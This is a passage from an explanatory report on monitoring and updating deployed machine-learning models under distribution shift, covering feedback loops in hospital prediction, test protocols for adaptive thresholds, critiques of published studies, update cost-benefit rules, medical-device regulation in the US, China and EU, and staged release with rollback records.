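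This can also happen without retraining. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the health system's own account of the study, describes a hospital that uses a sepsis model and then develops another to predict deaths. Because sepsis can lead to death, the first model has prevented some of the deaths needed to train the second. The study also examined two models in use at the same time. Mount Sinai concludes that data from any patient whose care a model has influenced may be unsuitable for training other models.

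The same problem can arise outside medicine. If a bank blocks a payment, no customer will complain of fraud, so using complaints as labels would teach its monitor that blocked payments are harmless. The bank can avoid this by having reviewers judge the payments themselves. A hospital usually can't do the same, because nobody can tell from the records whether a treated patient would have become ill without treatment.

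### Measuring a model that changes its own outcomes

This effect makes it hard even to tell whether a model needs retraining. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, study a model that predicts whether patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors offer some patients follow-up appointments, mostly those the model rates as high-risk. If the appointments work, fewer of these patients return, so the model's high-risk predictions look less accurate than they are. The patients without appointments are mostly low-risk, which makes the model's low-risk predictions look more accurate than they are.

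The bias can also go the other way. Feng and colleagues note that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model had rated high-risk. The predictions would then be partly self-fulfilling, and a poor model could look accurate.

One solution is to assign follow-up appointments partly at random, with known probabilities. The hospital then weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the care they received. If 20% of high-risk patients go without an appointment, each of those patients counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 patients when the hospital estimates how high-risk patients fare without one. If doctors decide who gets an appointment, the hospital can estimate the probabilities from its records. This works only if the records include everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, and if some patients of every kind receive each type of care.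 An accurate model makes the second condition harder to meet, because doctors who trust it will give appointments to nearly everyone it flags.

Feng and colleagues also describe a check that needs no such weights. The model predicts risk separately for patients with and without an appointment. The hospital compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the care the patient received, and adds up the errors in which the prediction was too extreme. A growing total triggers an alarm. For example, if the model predicts an 80% risk for a group but only 60% return, the average error is 20 points.

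They compared these methods in simulations with a sudden change after 500 patients. They varied which patients the change affected, whether it affected those with or without an appointment, and how large it was, for 12 settings in all. The naive method, which ignores the effect of treatment, gave erratic results. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected everyone, because the appointments had already made the model look worse before the change. In other settings, it was among the slowest.

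The check for extreme predictions was consistently the best of the methods that took treatment into account. Assigning appointments at random sped up detection only when the change affected patients with an appointment, and slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because there were fewer of these patients to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to use the check with ordinary hospital records. But an alarm may also mean that the predictions were too extreme for some group from the start. These results also come from simulations of one kind of model.

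To retrain the model, the hospital needs to know what the model predicted for each patient, whether a doctor saw the alert, and what care followed. It can then train the new model to predict the risk under each type of care, as in Feng and colleagues' example, instead of treating every patient who stayed well as low-risk. It should also keep records from before the model was in use, since the model can't have affected them. These records do become outdated as patients and treatments change.

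Withholding a small random share of alerts would provide new data on untreated patients. This may be acceptable for follow-up appointment reminders, but withholding a sepsis alert could lead to a patient's death.

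## Testing fixed and adaptive policies against each other

Most of the adaptive methods described so far come with tests that their own developers designed. These tests often use a fixed policy that nobody tried to set well. An operator choosing between policies should run them on the same recorded traffic and count the same harms and costs for each.

### A test protocol

The operator can replay old traffic as if it were arriving for the first time:

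1. Divide the records by date. Use the earlier part to choose every threshold, alarm limit and step size, and freeze these choices before looking at the later part.
2. Replay the later part in its original order. Shuffling would let an adaptive policy learn from cases that had not happened yet.
3. Release each label only when it would have arrived in the real service. If reviewers see only alerts, hide the labels of all other cases from the policy.
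4. Include long stretches without any shift.
5. Add some shifts that pass and some that last, and make them begin in the same way, because an operator can't tell them apart at first.
6. Include a fixed policy that someone has set with care. Choose its margin on the earlier data, and give it the same reviewers and the same fallback as the adaptive policies.
7. Repeat the replay with the shifts starting on different days, and report how much the results vary.

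The small grid-world experiments by Wibowo and colleagues show why stretches without a shift are useful. The researchers changed one part of the environment after 250 episodes of training and let the agents keep learning. They also ran each learning method in an unchanged environment. Without those runs, nobody could tell how much of the later improvement was recovery from the shift and how much was ordinary learning.

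A replay of the running example shows how much the result depends on which shifts the operator includes. Suppose the replay covers 100 days and reviewers can handle 1,500 alerts a day. The shock that raises all harmless scores by 1 begins on day 41 and lasts either 10 days or until the end of the replay. One fixed policy keeps the threshold at 2.33, and another adds a margin and keeps it at 2.88. The adaptive policy starts at 2.33, moves to 3.33 five days after the shock begins, and moves back five days after it ends.

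| Policy | Measure | No shock | 10-day shock | 60-day shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no margin | Days over 1,500 alerts | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| | Harmful requests below the threshold | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Fixed, with margin | Days over 1,500 alerts | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| | Harmful requests below the threshold | 22,600 | 22,600 | 22,600 |
| Adaptive | Days over 1,500 alerts | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| | Harmful requests below the threshold | 12,500 | 14,400 | 22,900 |

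During the 60-day shock, the fixed policy with a margin and the adaptive policy let about the same number of harmful requests pass below the threshold. In the quiet replay, which has no shock, the policy with a margin lets through 10,100 more than the adaptive policy. An operator who tested only the shock would miss this difference. The fixed policy without a margin lets the fewest harmful requests pass below the threshold, but it produces 9,570 alerts on each day of the shock, and reviewers who take them in order of arrival reach only 59 of the 375 real ones.

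The adaptive policy does well here partly because the example assumes that it detects every shock and never reacts to anything else. If it treated an ordinary week as a shock, it would miss 189 more harmful requests a day, or about 1,300 over the week. A test can reveal this problem only if it includes ordinary weeks.

An operator can't resolve every question by replaying old records, because the records have the missing labels and feedback loops described earlier, and the attackers in them don't respond to the policy the operator is testing.

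### What to measure

The *time above the risk limit* is the share of days or cases in which the risk exceeds a limit the operator set before the test. It doesn't reflect the size of the excess, so the operator should also record the *worst period*, such as the week with the most missed harm. An average can conceal such a period, since a policy with an average error rate of 5% over 100 days might have had a rate of 4% on 90 of them and 14% on the other ten. An average can also conceal a high error rate in one subgroup, so the operator should record the *worst subgroup* too.

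The *recovery time* runs from the start of the shift until the risk is back within its limit and has stayed there for a set period, such as a week. Without the set period, a single day within the limit by chance would count as recovery. If the risk never exceeds the limit under a policy, that policy's recovery time is zero.

*False alarms* are alarms or changes that a policy produces during stretches without a shift. The *cost* includes labels, reviews, computing, engineers' time and every case handed to a person. The operator should report each item in its own unit before adding them up, because the total depends on the prices the operator assumes.

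How well a policy performs after its inputs change matters as well as how far its performance falls. Wibowo and colleagues compared published results for several learning methods in a driving simulator. In the hardest weather, DrQ lost 40% of its training score and SRM lost 51%, but SRM still scored 45 to DrQ's 23 because its training score was much higher. An operator who compared monitors only by how far their detection rates fell could likewise choose the worse one.

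### Drift2Act: a controller with a risk check

Few published tests compare complete policies, including what happens after an alarm. One that does is Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*. Their software, Drift2Act, chooses between several responses to a shift:

1. It compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 stored ones, and estimates the probability of a covariate shift, a concept drift, a shift in one subgroup, or none.
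2. People label a random sample of recent cases.
3. From these labels, the software calculates an upper bound on the recent error rate.
4. If the bound is at most 20%, the software does nothing or takes a cheap action, such as recalibrating, adapting the model to recent inputs or requesting more labels.
5. If the bound is above 20%, the software hands cases to people and schedules a rollback or retraining.

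In one test, a model had to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. The images arrived one hospital at a time, and images from one hospital appeared again later to test whether a policy had overreacted in the meantime. A violation was any time step with an error rate above 20%.

| Policy | Cost | Violations | Recovery time in steps | Lowest subgroup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
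| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 71% |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 79% |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 77% |
| Abstaining at low confidence | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 74% |
| Controller without the risk check | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 78% |
| Controller with the risk check | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 81% |

Adding the risk check to the controller cut violations from 7 to 0 and raised the cost by 5.9, but the total was still less than half the cost of constant adaptation. The full controller also had at most one violation on two other image streams and on a stream of Amazon reviews. In the hospital test, it intervened needlessly, with the risk already below the limit, in 10% of time steps, compared with 82% for constant adaptation.

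The figures behind these results are inconsistent, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence for adaptive policies. Lamaakal and colleagues set the costs in units of their own rather than measuring money or time: 0.05 for a label, 0.2 for a recalibration, 0.3 for handing over cases, 1 for an adaptation, 1.5 for a rollback and 12 for a retraining. The reported totals don't follow from these unit costs. On one of the other streams, scheduled retraining cost 36.0, which is exactly three retrainings. With one retraining every 1,200 steps, that stream must have had at least 3,600 steps. Constant adaptation, at 1 unit a step, should then have cost at least 3,600, but the reported total is 52. The policy that only raises alarms takes none of the actions that have a cost, so its total should have been zero.

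The violation counts also conflict with the recovery times. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps from the start of a shift until the risk is back within the limit. The risk is above the limit during all of those steps, so a recovery time of 62 means at least 62 violations, but the table has none.

The risk check can't have worked exactly as described either. The software requests at most 64 labels per step, and with 64 labels the published formula adds about 30 percentage points to the observed error rate. The bound would therefore exceed 20% even if all 64 answers were correct, and a controller that followed the description would constantly hand cases to people.

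#### Label delay and handed-over cases

In the main test, every requested label arrived after exactly 50 steps. Lamaakal and colleagues also tried other delays on the hospital images:

| Delay in steps | Cost | Violations | Recovery time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 | 0 | 54 |
| 50 | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |
| 100 | 26.2 | 1 | 78 |

A longer delay slowed recovery and raised the cost. But even 100 steps is short compared with the 1,024 recent cases over which the software estimates the error rate. These labels also come from people who answer on request, whereas a bank that waits weeks for customers to report fraud might receive its first useful labels after the shift has ended. The label budget matters too. With 1,000 labels instead of 3,000, the controller had two violations and took 86 steps to recover.

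The comparison also lacks a conservative fixed rule. The alarms-only policy isn't a realistic way to run a service, because nobody responds to the alarms. The only fixed rule that acts is the one that abstains when the model's confidence is below 60%. It had 14 violations, but Lamaakal and colleagues did not try a stricter cutoff, such as 80% or 90%.

A stricter cutoff might have done much better because, once a policy can abstain, violations depend only on the cases the system decides itself. Suppose a model would get 300 of 1,000 cases wrong. If it hands 400 cases to people, including 200 it would have got wrong, it makes 100 errors in the remaining 600, and its error rate falls from 30% to 17%. That is within the limit, although the model has not improved. The paper doesn't report what share of cases each policy handed over, so part of the controller's advantage may come from passing cases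 to people.

The hospital test therefore supports checking a random sample of labels before letting a system carry on. It can't show how much that check saves, or whether a cautious fixed rule would have done as well.

### Updating a credit model

A study of loans has clearer arithmetic and a longer record. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replayed 1.35 million loans in yearly batches. They trained a model on loans from June 2007 to the end of 2009 to predict which borrowers would default. They then tested four policies on the loans from 2010 to 2018:

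- never updating the model
- recalibrating it every year on the previous year's loans
- retraining it every year on the previous three years' loans
- updating it only when a drift score is high, with the type of update depending on the score and on the model's recent performance

A recalibration cost 1 unit and a retraining 5. The study also measured how steady each policy was. Its *volatility* is the average, from one year to the next, of

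change in AUROC + change in calibration error

where both changes count as positive, whether they are improvements or declines. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and the actual default rates.

| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Volatility | Volatility from declines only | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 9 |
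| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years. It achieved about 60% of the AUROC gain from retraining every year, at about a quarter of the cost. It improved calibration much less.

Yearly recalibration lowered the average calibration error but made it less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that the method reacts to noise because it fits a flexible curve to a single year of loans. For a bank, each jump in the predicted probabilities can mean new loan cutoffs and another round of approval.

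Volatility is an odd target, though, because it is zero for a model that is equally bad every year and high for one that improves sharply after retraining. If only declines count, the steadiest policy was yearly retraining rather than triggered updating.

#### Thresholds from the test years

The main weakness is that the study chose its triggers using data an operator in 2010 would not have had. It built the candidate thresholds from the drift scores of 2010 to 2018, the same years on which it compared the policies. Of 69 pairs of thresholds, 23 led to different sequences of updates, and the study picked the least volatile sequence that cost at most 15. The choice was also fragile, since a policy with one fewer recalibration had a volatility of 0.035, which is worse than never updating.

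The differences in volatility are small compared with their uncertainty. The 95% intervals mostly overlap, at 0.026 to 0.069 for triggered updates, 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining and 0.033 to 0.078 for no updates. The measured value for no updates, 0.032, is below its own interval, probably because the study drew the nine years at random to calculate the intervals. This puts distant years next to each other and makes the jumps between adjacent years look larger.

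The triggered policy's reported cost of 12 also needs correcting, because one retraining and two recalibrations come to 5 + 2 = 7. The reported total would make sense if it included another 5 for training the first model, but then the total for the policy without updates should include that 5 too. Correcting the figure to 7 would lower the triggered policy's cost, so the error doesn't favour that policy.

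The replay also assumes that the outcomes of a year's loans are known by the end of that year, which favours every policy that updates. Borrowers often default later, so with realistic delays each update would have used older or incomplete outcomes.

The trigger also doesn't account for the model's performance, since the drift score compares only the inputs. When the score is low, the policy does nothing, however badly the model is performing, so concept drift alone would not trigger an update. When the score is very high, the policy retrains even if the model is still performing well.

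For these reasons, the study is weak evidence that triggered updates beat a schedule. It is better evidence that more frequent updates don't always make a model steadier. Yearly recalibration had the highest volatility of the four policies, and because it follows a schedule, it needs no threshold chosen on the test years.

### Nine years of records from veterans' hospitals

Sharon Davis and colleagues have used records from US veterans' hospitals to compare policies for updating models. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), they built seven models to predict a sudden loss of kidney function in hospital patients and tested them on data from the following nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. The regression models drifted more than the random forest and the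 neural network.

A fixed threshold on such a model would gradually flag more patients. Shire and Kim found the same problem after model updates, but here the patients and their care changed instead of the model.

Davis and colleagues compared three policies in *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (2019). The first never updated the model, the second refitted it every year, and the third used a statistical test to choose the simplest update that the new data justified. The third policy mostly led to occasional recalibration, and its predictions were better calibrated than those of the other two. The models also differed in how often they needed updates and how large those updates had to be, so a schedule that suits one model may not suit another.

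This comparison is more convincing than the credit study because the test uses only the data available at the time. But the test was compared only with two extremes, so the result doesn't show that it works better than recalibrating on a fixed schedule. In related work, Davis and colleagues found that the test can recommend a simpler update than would have been best when samples of new data are small. A small hospital might therefore benefit less from it than the veterans' system, which can pool its records.

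### Combining several models

Some services use several classifiers and combine their probability estimates. The operator can adapt such a system by changing the weight of each classifier, without retraining any of them. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, compared three ways to set the weights. One fixed them after the initial training, another recalculated them on a sliding window of recent cases, and the third gradually reduced the influence of older cases. The table shows the share of positive cases, such as attacks on a network, that the combined system missed.

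| Shift | Fixed weights | Sliding window | Gradual fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 15.2% | 11.9% | 12.7% |
| Gradual | 5.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Recurring | 16.0% | 12.7% | 13.6% |

The sliding window reduced misses by about a fifth under sudden and recurring shifts. Under a gradual shift, fixed weights did slightly better. The study doesn't report how much these results varied between runs, so the difference of 0.2 points may be chance.

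It also gives no false-positive rates for this comparison, and a system can miss fewer attacks by flagging more cases. This happened in another experiment in the same paper, which combined eight classifiers, four of them based on a language model. Compared with a simple average, weighting the classifiers by their contribution cut misses from 38.6% to 29.6% but raised the false-positive rate from 5.2% to 13.1%. In the running example, that would add almost 8,000 false alerts a day. The adaptive weights in the table may have caused a similar increase.

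Wang also compared an adaptive method with a very well-set fixed rule, namely the fixed weights that turn out, after all the data are in, to have been the best. The method raises the weight of a classifier after each case in which its estimate improved the combined one. The proof shows that with n classifiers and T cases, the method's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most

2 × √(T × ln n)

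For five classifiers, this is about 80 after 1,000 cases, or 0.08 per case, and the gap per case should shrink as T grows. In the experiment, the gap was 7.4 after 100 cases, 36.4 after 500 and 80.8 after 1,000. The gap per case was 0.074, 0.073 and 0.081, so it did not shrink. Nobody can know the best fixed weights in advance, but the result shows that a good fixed setting can do better than adapting after every case for quite a long time.

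The method also needs the true outcome of every case, so late or missing labels weaken it, as they do adaptive conformal inference.

### When an update is worth its cost

An operator who has detected a shift has to decide whether to respond. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2024), whom Rahman and Tabassum cite, treat retraining as a yes-or-no decision that weighs the cost of an update against the accuracy lost by keeping the old model. Drift2Act extends this decision to several actions. For each one, it subtracts a multiple of the cost from the expected benefit and applies a large penalty if the risk is likely to stay above the limit.

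Lamaakal and colleagues estimated the expected benefits of adapting and retraining a model by simulating shifts, for instance by swapping labels. Under a covariate shift, adapting reduced the error rate by an average of 7 percentage points and retraining by 8.5, at 12 times the price. Under concept drift, adapting reduced it by only 3 points and retraining by 10.5. The best response therefore depends on the type of shift, which the operator may not know. Because the shifts were artificial, the figures may not apply to a real service.

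A simpler rule needs only rough estimates. Suppose that

- h is the harm that the adjustment would prevent each day
- D is the number of days that the shift will last
- a is the number of days before the adjustment takes effect
- C is the cost of the update
- p is the chance that the update is bad, and L is the loss if it is.

The adjustment saves h on each of the D − a days on which it works. It is worth making if these savings exceed the expected costs:

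h × (D − a) > C + p × L

Suppose the harm is 10 a day, the adjustment takes 5 days, the update costs 100, and there is a 10% chance of losing 500. The right-hand side is 100 + 0.1 × 500 = 150.

- If the shift lasts 30 days, the adjustment saves 10 × 25 = 250, so the operator should adjust.
- If it lasts 10 days, the adjustment saves 10 × 5 = 50, so the operator should keep the old settings.

The break-even point is 5 + 150 ÷ 10 = 20 days. All the quantities have to be in the same unit, so the operator has to put a price on missed harm. If it is unsure of the price, it can try several and see whether the decision changes.

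#### If the length of the shift is unknown

The operator usually has to guess how long a shift will last. If it will last either 10 or 30 days, and q is the probability of 30, the expected saving is 250q + 50(1 − q). This exceeds 150 only if q is above 50%. Records of past shifts can help the operator estimate q. For example, if six of eight similar surges ended within two weeks, the operator has little reason to adjust.

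The operator could also wait until it is clear whether the shift will end. But if it waits 10 days before starting the adjustment, the new settings take effect after day 15 and save 10 × 15 = 150, which only just covers the cost.

#### Updates that don't help or stay too long

Many updates neither work fully nor do damage, but the rule so far assumes that every update does one or the other. For example, only 44 of Sandoval and Topcu's 79 successful monitor repairs caught more harm than before. If an adjustment has a 56% chance of working, the expected saving over a 30-day shift falls from 250 to about 140 and the break-even point rises from 20 days to about 32, so the operator should no longer adjust.

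An adjustment can also outlast the shift. If the new settings do 10 units of harm a day under normal conditions, and the operator takes 5 days to notice that the shift is over, the delay adds 50 to the right-hand side. With the original figures, this raises the break-even point from 20 to 25 days. The delay matters most for short shifts, since the same 5 days are a larger part of the total.

A test before release can lower the chance of a bad update, but it takes time. Suppose that a bad update causes 500 units of harm and that 3 days of testing reduce its chance from 10% to 2%. The test then prevents 0.08 × 500 = 40 units of harm on average, but the existing harm continues for 3 more days. Testing is worthwhile if that harm is below about 13 units a day, or if a fallback can keep it below that level during the test.

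A temporary fallback can also be the better choice by itself. Suppose that handing the affected cases to people starts at once, prevents the same harm of 10 a day and costs 6 a day in wages. The fallback then gains 4 a day for as long as the input shift lasts.

| Length of shift | Net gain from adjusting | Net gain from the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | −100 | 40 |
| 30 days | 100 | 120 |
| 60 days | 400 | 240 |

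The fallback does better in short input shifts because it needs no upfront work, and the adjustment does better in long ones because it adds no daily work. An operator who can't tell how long a shift will last can start with the fallback while preparing the adjustment. This works only if enough people are free to handle the cases.

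## Approving, recording and reversing changes

An operator who finds a change worthwhile must still decide who may approve it, what test it must pass and how to undo it. Medical-device regulators face the same questions when a manufacturer wants to update authorised software, and their answers differ.

### Locked and changing algorithms

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined a *locked* algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An *adaptive* algorithm can change as it processes new data. Gerke, Babic and colleagues report in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020) that every AI device the FDA had authorised by early 2020 was locked.

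By this definition, a monitor with frozen weights isn't locked if adaptive conformal inference moves its threshold, because the same request might raise an alert one day but not the next. A model that engineers retrain by hand twice a year is locked between releases.

Locking a system keeps it the same as the version the developer tested and makes mistakes easier to investigate. If a locked monitor misses a harmful request, engineers can run the request through it again and get the same score. If the threshold changes after every case, they also need to know what it was when the monitor missed the request.

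Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021) conclude in their literature review, *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, that locked algorithms are easier to assess than adaptive ones but not inherently safer. Locked algorithms can do more harm than adaptive ones if outdated training data lead them to wrong results.

In 2016, international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis from one based on signs of inflammation to one based on failing organs. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically when researchers tested them against the new one (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*). This concept drift would have affected a locked model as much as any other.

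Strict locking can also discourage repairs. Gerke and colleagues point out that if every change needs a new review, a manufacturer may put off an update because of the cost and because proposing one suggests that the current product is deficient.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's answer is the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress put such plans into law in December 2022. The current advice on writing them for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It keeps the three parts of the FDA's December 2024 version:

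1. The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes and specifies how the changed device should perform.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the results that a change must achieve to pass.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the plan and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

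Baumhardt (2025) writes in *Small Change* that the description should cover a limited number of changes. For each change, it should state whether people or software will make it, when, and how widely the manufacturer will release it. A plan can include automatic updates, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, so the agency no longer treats locking as the only option.

Two details of the 2024 text guard against gradual decline. The data for testing a change should be independent of the data used to train and tune the model, and should generally come from different sites. And if another manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one, it must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Because that version stays fixed, like the reference that alarms need, a series of small changes can't lower the standard for later devices.

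The guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law. But the law lets the FDA require a manufacturer to notify it if a device stops working as intended under a plan.

### A threshold with a permitted range

An operator can write a similar plan for a monitor that isn't a medical device, with its own risk committee in place of the regulator. In the running example, the plan might read as follows:

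- *Modification:* Staff may move the threshold at most once a month, and only between 2.0 and 2.6. They may not change the monitor itself.
- *Protocol:* Staff choose the new threshold on one set of recent requests and test it on another, with 6,400 harmless and 400 harmful cases. It passes if it flags at most 1.25% of the harmless cases and at least 65% of the harmful ones.
- *Impact:* On an ordinary day, a threshold of 2.0 would produce about 2,680 alerts, which is more than the 1,500 that reviewers can handle. A threshold of 2.6 would miss about 172 harmful requests instead of 125.

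The impact assessment already shows that the operator can't use the lower end of the range without extra reviewers. The table shows what the plan permits in three situations, assuming staff aim for a 1% false-positive rate in each.

| What has changed | New threshold | Detection rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless scores rise by 0.2 | 2.53 | 68% | Staff may make the change |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.2 and harmful scores fall by 0.5 | 2.53 | 49% | The threshold is in range but fails the test |
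| Harmless scores rise by 1 | 3.33 | 37% | The threshold is out of range |

In the second situation, a range without a test would have let the operator adopt a threshold that misses half of all harm. In the third, the operator has to use a fallback or ask the committee for a new decision. That takes longer, but the committee should decide whether to cut detection from 75% to 37%.

A bad threshold can still pass the test by luck. If a threshold's true detection rate is 60%, it has about a 2% chance of flagging at least 65% of 400 cases. If staff tried 12 such thresholds, each on a fresh sample, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one would pass. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts. Some of the harmful test cases must also come from sources other than reviewed alerts, as with any estimate of detection.

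### Rules in China and the EU

China's medical-device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, doesn't allow a device to learn while in use. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) explains that the algorithm must be locked and that the regulator classifies later changes as major or minor. A new algorithm normally counts as a major change, which needs a new review. Retraining the same algorithm on new data is a major change only if the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. The manufacturer can handle minor changes through its own quality management.

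Comparing each version with the last registered one keeps small declines from adding up unnoticed. But statistical significance depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the change. Suppose a manufacturer tests the old and new versions on separate samples, and detection falls from 75% to 70%. With 200 harmful cases in each sample, the difference isn't significant and the change would count as minor, but with 2,000 it would count as major. A rule that also set a minimum sample size or a maximum acceptable decline would remove the advantage of running a small test.

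Liu and Yu acknowledge that there is little direct public evidence that China's approach makes devices safer. They cite AI models that did well in research but worse in hospitals as a reason for caution, but that evidence supports careful review before approval more than it supports a ban on learning afterwards.

The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning. Under Article 43, a change to such a system doesn't require a new assessment if the provider defined the change at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Retraining a monitor on its own verdicts could create such a loop.

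Article 72 requires providers to carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, note that the article applies to a bank only if the bank is the system's provider. A bank that uses someone else's credit-scoring system has separate duties as a deployer.

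The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The first date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and the second is for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

EU medical-device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of guidance on continuously validating adaptive algorithms as one of the law's gaps. A manufacturer may therefore know that it has to keep checking a device that uses them, but not which checks would satisfy the authorities.

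### Trying the new version beside the old one

Fosset and colleagues describe how a hospital might carry out an approved change, using an invented sepsis model:

1. Three months after release, the oversight team finds that the model's risk estimates have become less accurate for patients aged 70 and over.
2. Software turns off alerts for these patients, who continue to receive standard care. Other patients' alerts stay on.
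3. The team finds that a change in the hospital's workflow has altered the timing of the model's inputs.
4. Engineers recalibrate the model, after checking that the plan permits this.
5. The new version runs in *silent mode* for seven days, producing predictions that don't reach the doctors.
6. If it passes, it replaces the old version, and the team keeps checking its calibration.

Turning off the alerts only for older patients does less harm than turning them off for everyone, but those patients lose whatever protection the faulty alerts still gave them.

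A seven-day trial is long enough to reveal many software faults, but it may be too short to measure the detection rate. If three of the older patients develop sepsis each day, the trial includes only 21 cases. A true detection rate of 62% could easily be measured as 41% or 83%.

An operator learns more from a silent trial by examining the cases on which the versions disagree. Suppose harmless scores in the running example have risen by 0.2, and the operator tries a threshold of 2.53 alongside the old one of 2.33. The two would disagree about roughly 706 requests a day, 34 of them harmful. Reviewers can label a sample of these requests instead of searching all the traffic.

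A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the new version. Gerke and colleagues discuss an FDA example in which an updated patient monitor gives its warnings 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Despite this apparent improvement, doctors might start to dismiss the warnings because the danger no longer follows so soon after the alert.

### Staged release and rollback

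In a *staged release*, the new version first serves a small share of users, so its alerts reach real reviewers while most of the service runs on the old version. Suppose an operator uses a retrained monitor on a random 5% of accounts, which together send about 25 harmful requests a day. If a fault cuts the new monitor's detection rate from 75% to 37%, the service misses about 10 more harmful requests a day, compared with 190 more if every account had switched at once.

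Comparing the new version with the old one also helps to explain a fall in real alerts. Alerts will fall in both groups of accounts if attackers become less active, but only in the new version's group if that version is faulty. The operator should assign whole accounts to each version, not single requests, because an attacker whose request was blocked could otherwise repeat it until it reached the weaker version.

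A *rollback trigger* is a result that makes the operator return to the previous version. For example, the operator could roll back if the new monitor's rate of real alerts per request over three days is below 70% of the old monitor's. If the new monitor works as well as the old one, it should find about 56 real alerts in that time, and the chance of an unnecessary rollback is about 1%. If it has the fault, it should find about 28, and the chance that the trigger misses the fault is about 2%. Choosing the trigger before the release keeps people who worked on the update from explaining away a bad result.

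A rollback works only if the old version can still run. The operator has to keep that version's model, monitor, threshold and calibration set together, because restoring an old model under a newer threshold could cause the same mismatch as an update. If the inputs have shifted since the last release, the old version may be unsafe too, in which case the operator needs a fallback. A rollback also doesn't reverse actions the system has already taken, such as refunds.

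De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at the bank Santander's AI lab propose different speeds for widening and narrowing an AI agent's authority. An increase needs human approval, evidence, a way to roll back and a time limit, while a violation can lead to an immediate reduction. They present this as a design to test and don't claim that it works in production. The design suits permissions well. But as Meta's crisis measures showed, neither raising nor lowering a threshold is always safe, so a platform needs to check changes in both directions.

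### What a change record contains

Fosset and colleagues recommend keeping each model version together with its training data, features, settings and release notes. An oversight policy needs a similar record for changes to thresholds, review and fallbacks. For the permitted threshold change in the example, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Policy 14, replacing policy 13 |
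| Change | Threshold raised from 2.33 to 2.53, with the same monitor and fallback |
| Reason | False-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.7% after new customers joined |
| Authority | Approved plan, which permits thresholds from 2.0 to 2.6 |
| Test results | 1.0% of 6,400 harmless cases and 68% of 400 harmful cases flagged |
| Expected cost | 34 more harmful requests missed each day |
| Owner | Head of monitoring, by name |
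| Approver | Risk officer, by name |
| Release | Silent trial for 7 days, then 5% of accounts for 3 days, then all accounts |
| Rollback trigger | More than 20 harmful cases in a sample of 200 scoring between the two thresholds |
| Expiry | Returns to policy 13 after 90 days unless the owner renews it |

The record should include the expected downside of a change, such as more missed harm, even if the change is clearly worthwhile. Otherwise, someone who later sees more missed harm can't tell whether the policy is working as planned. The record should also include the exact date and time of each release, because a jump in alerts may come from the policy rather than the traffic. Engineers who later retrain the monitor also need to know which threshold was in force when reviewers labelled each case.

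An adaptive policy may change its threshold thousands of times a day, too often for people to approve each change. People can instead approve the rule that sets the threshold, including its step size and limits, while the software logs every value. Any change to that rule gets a full record.

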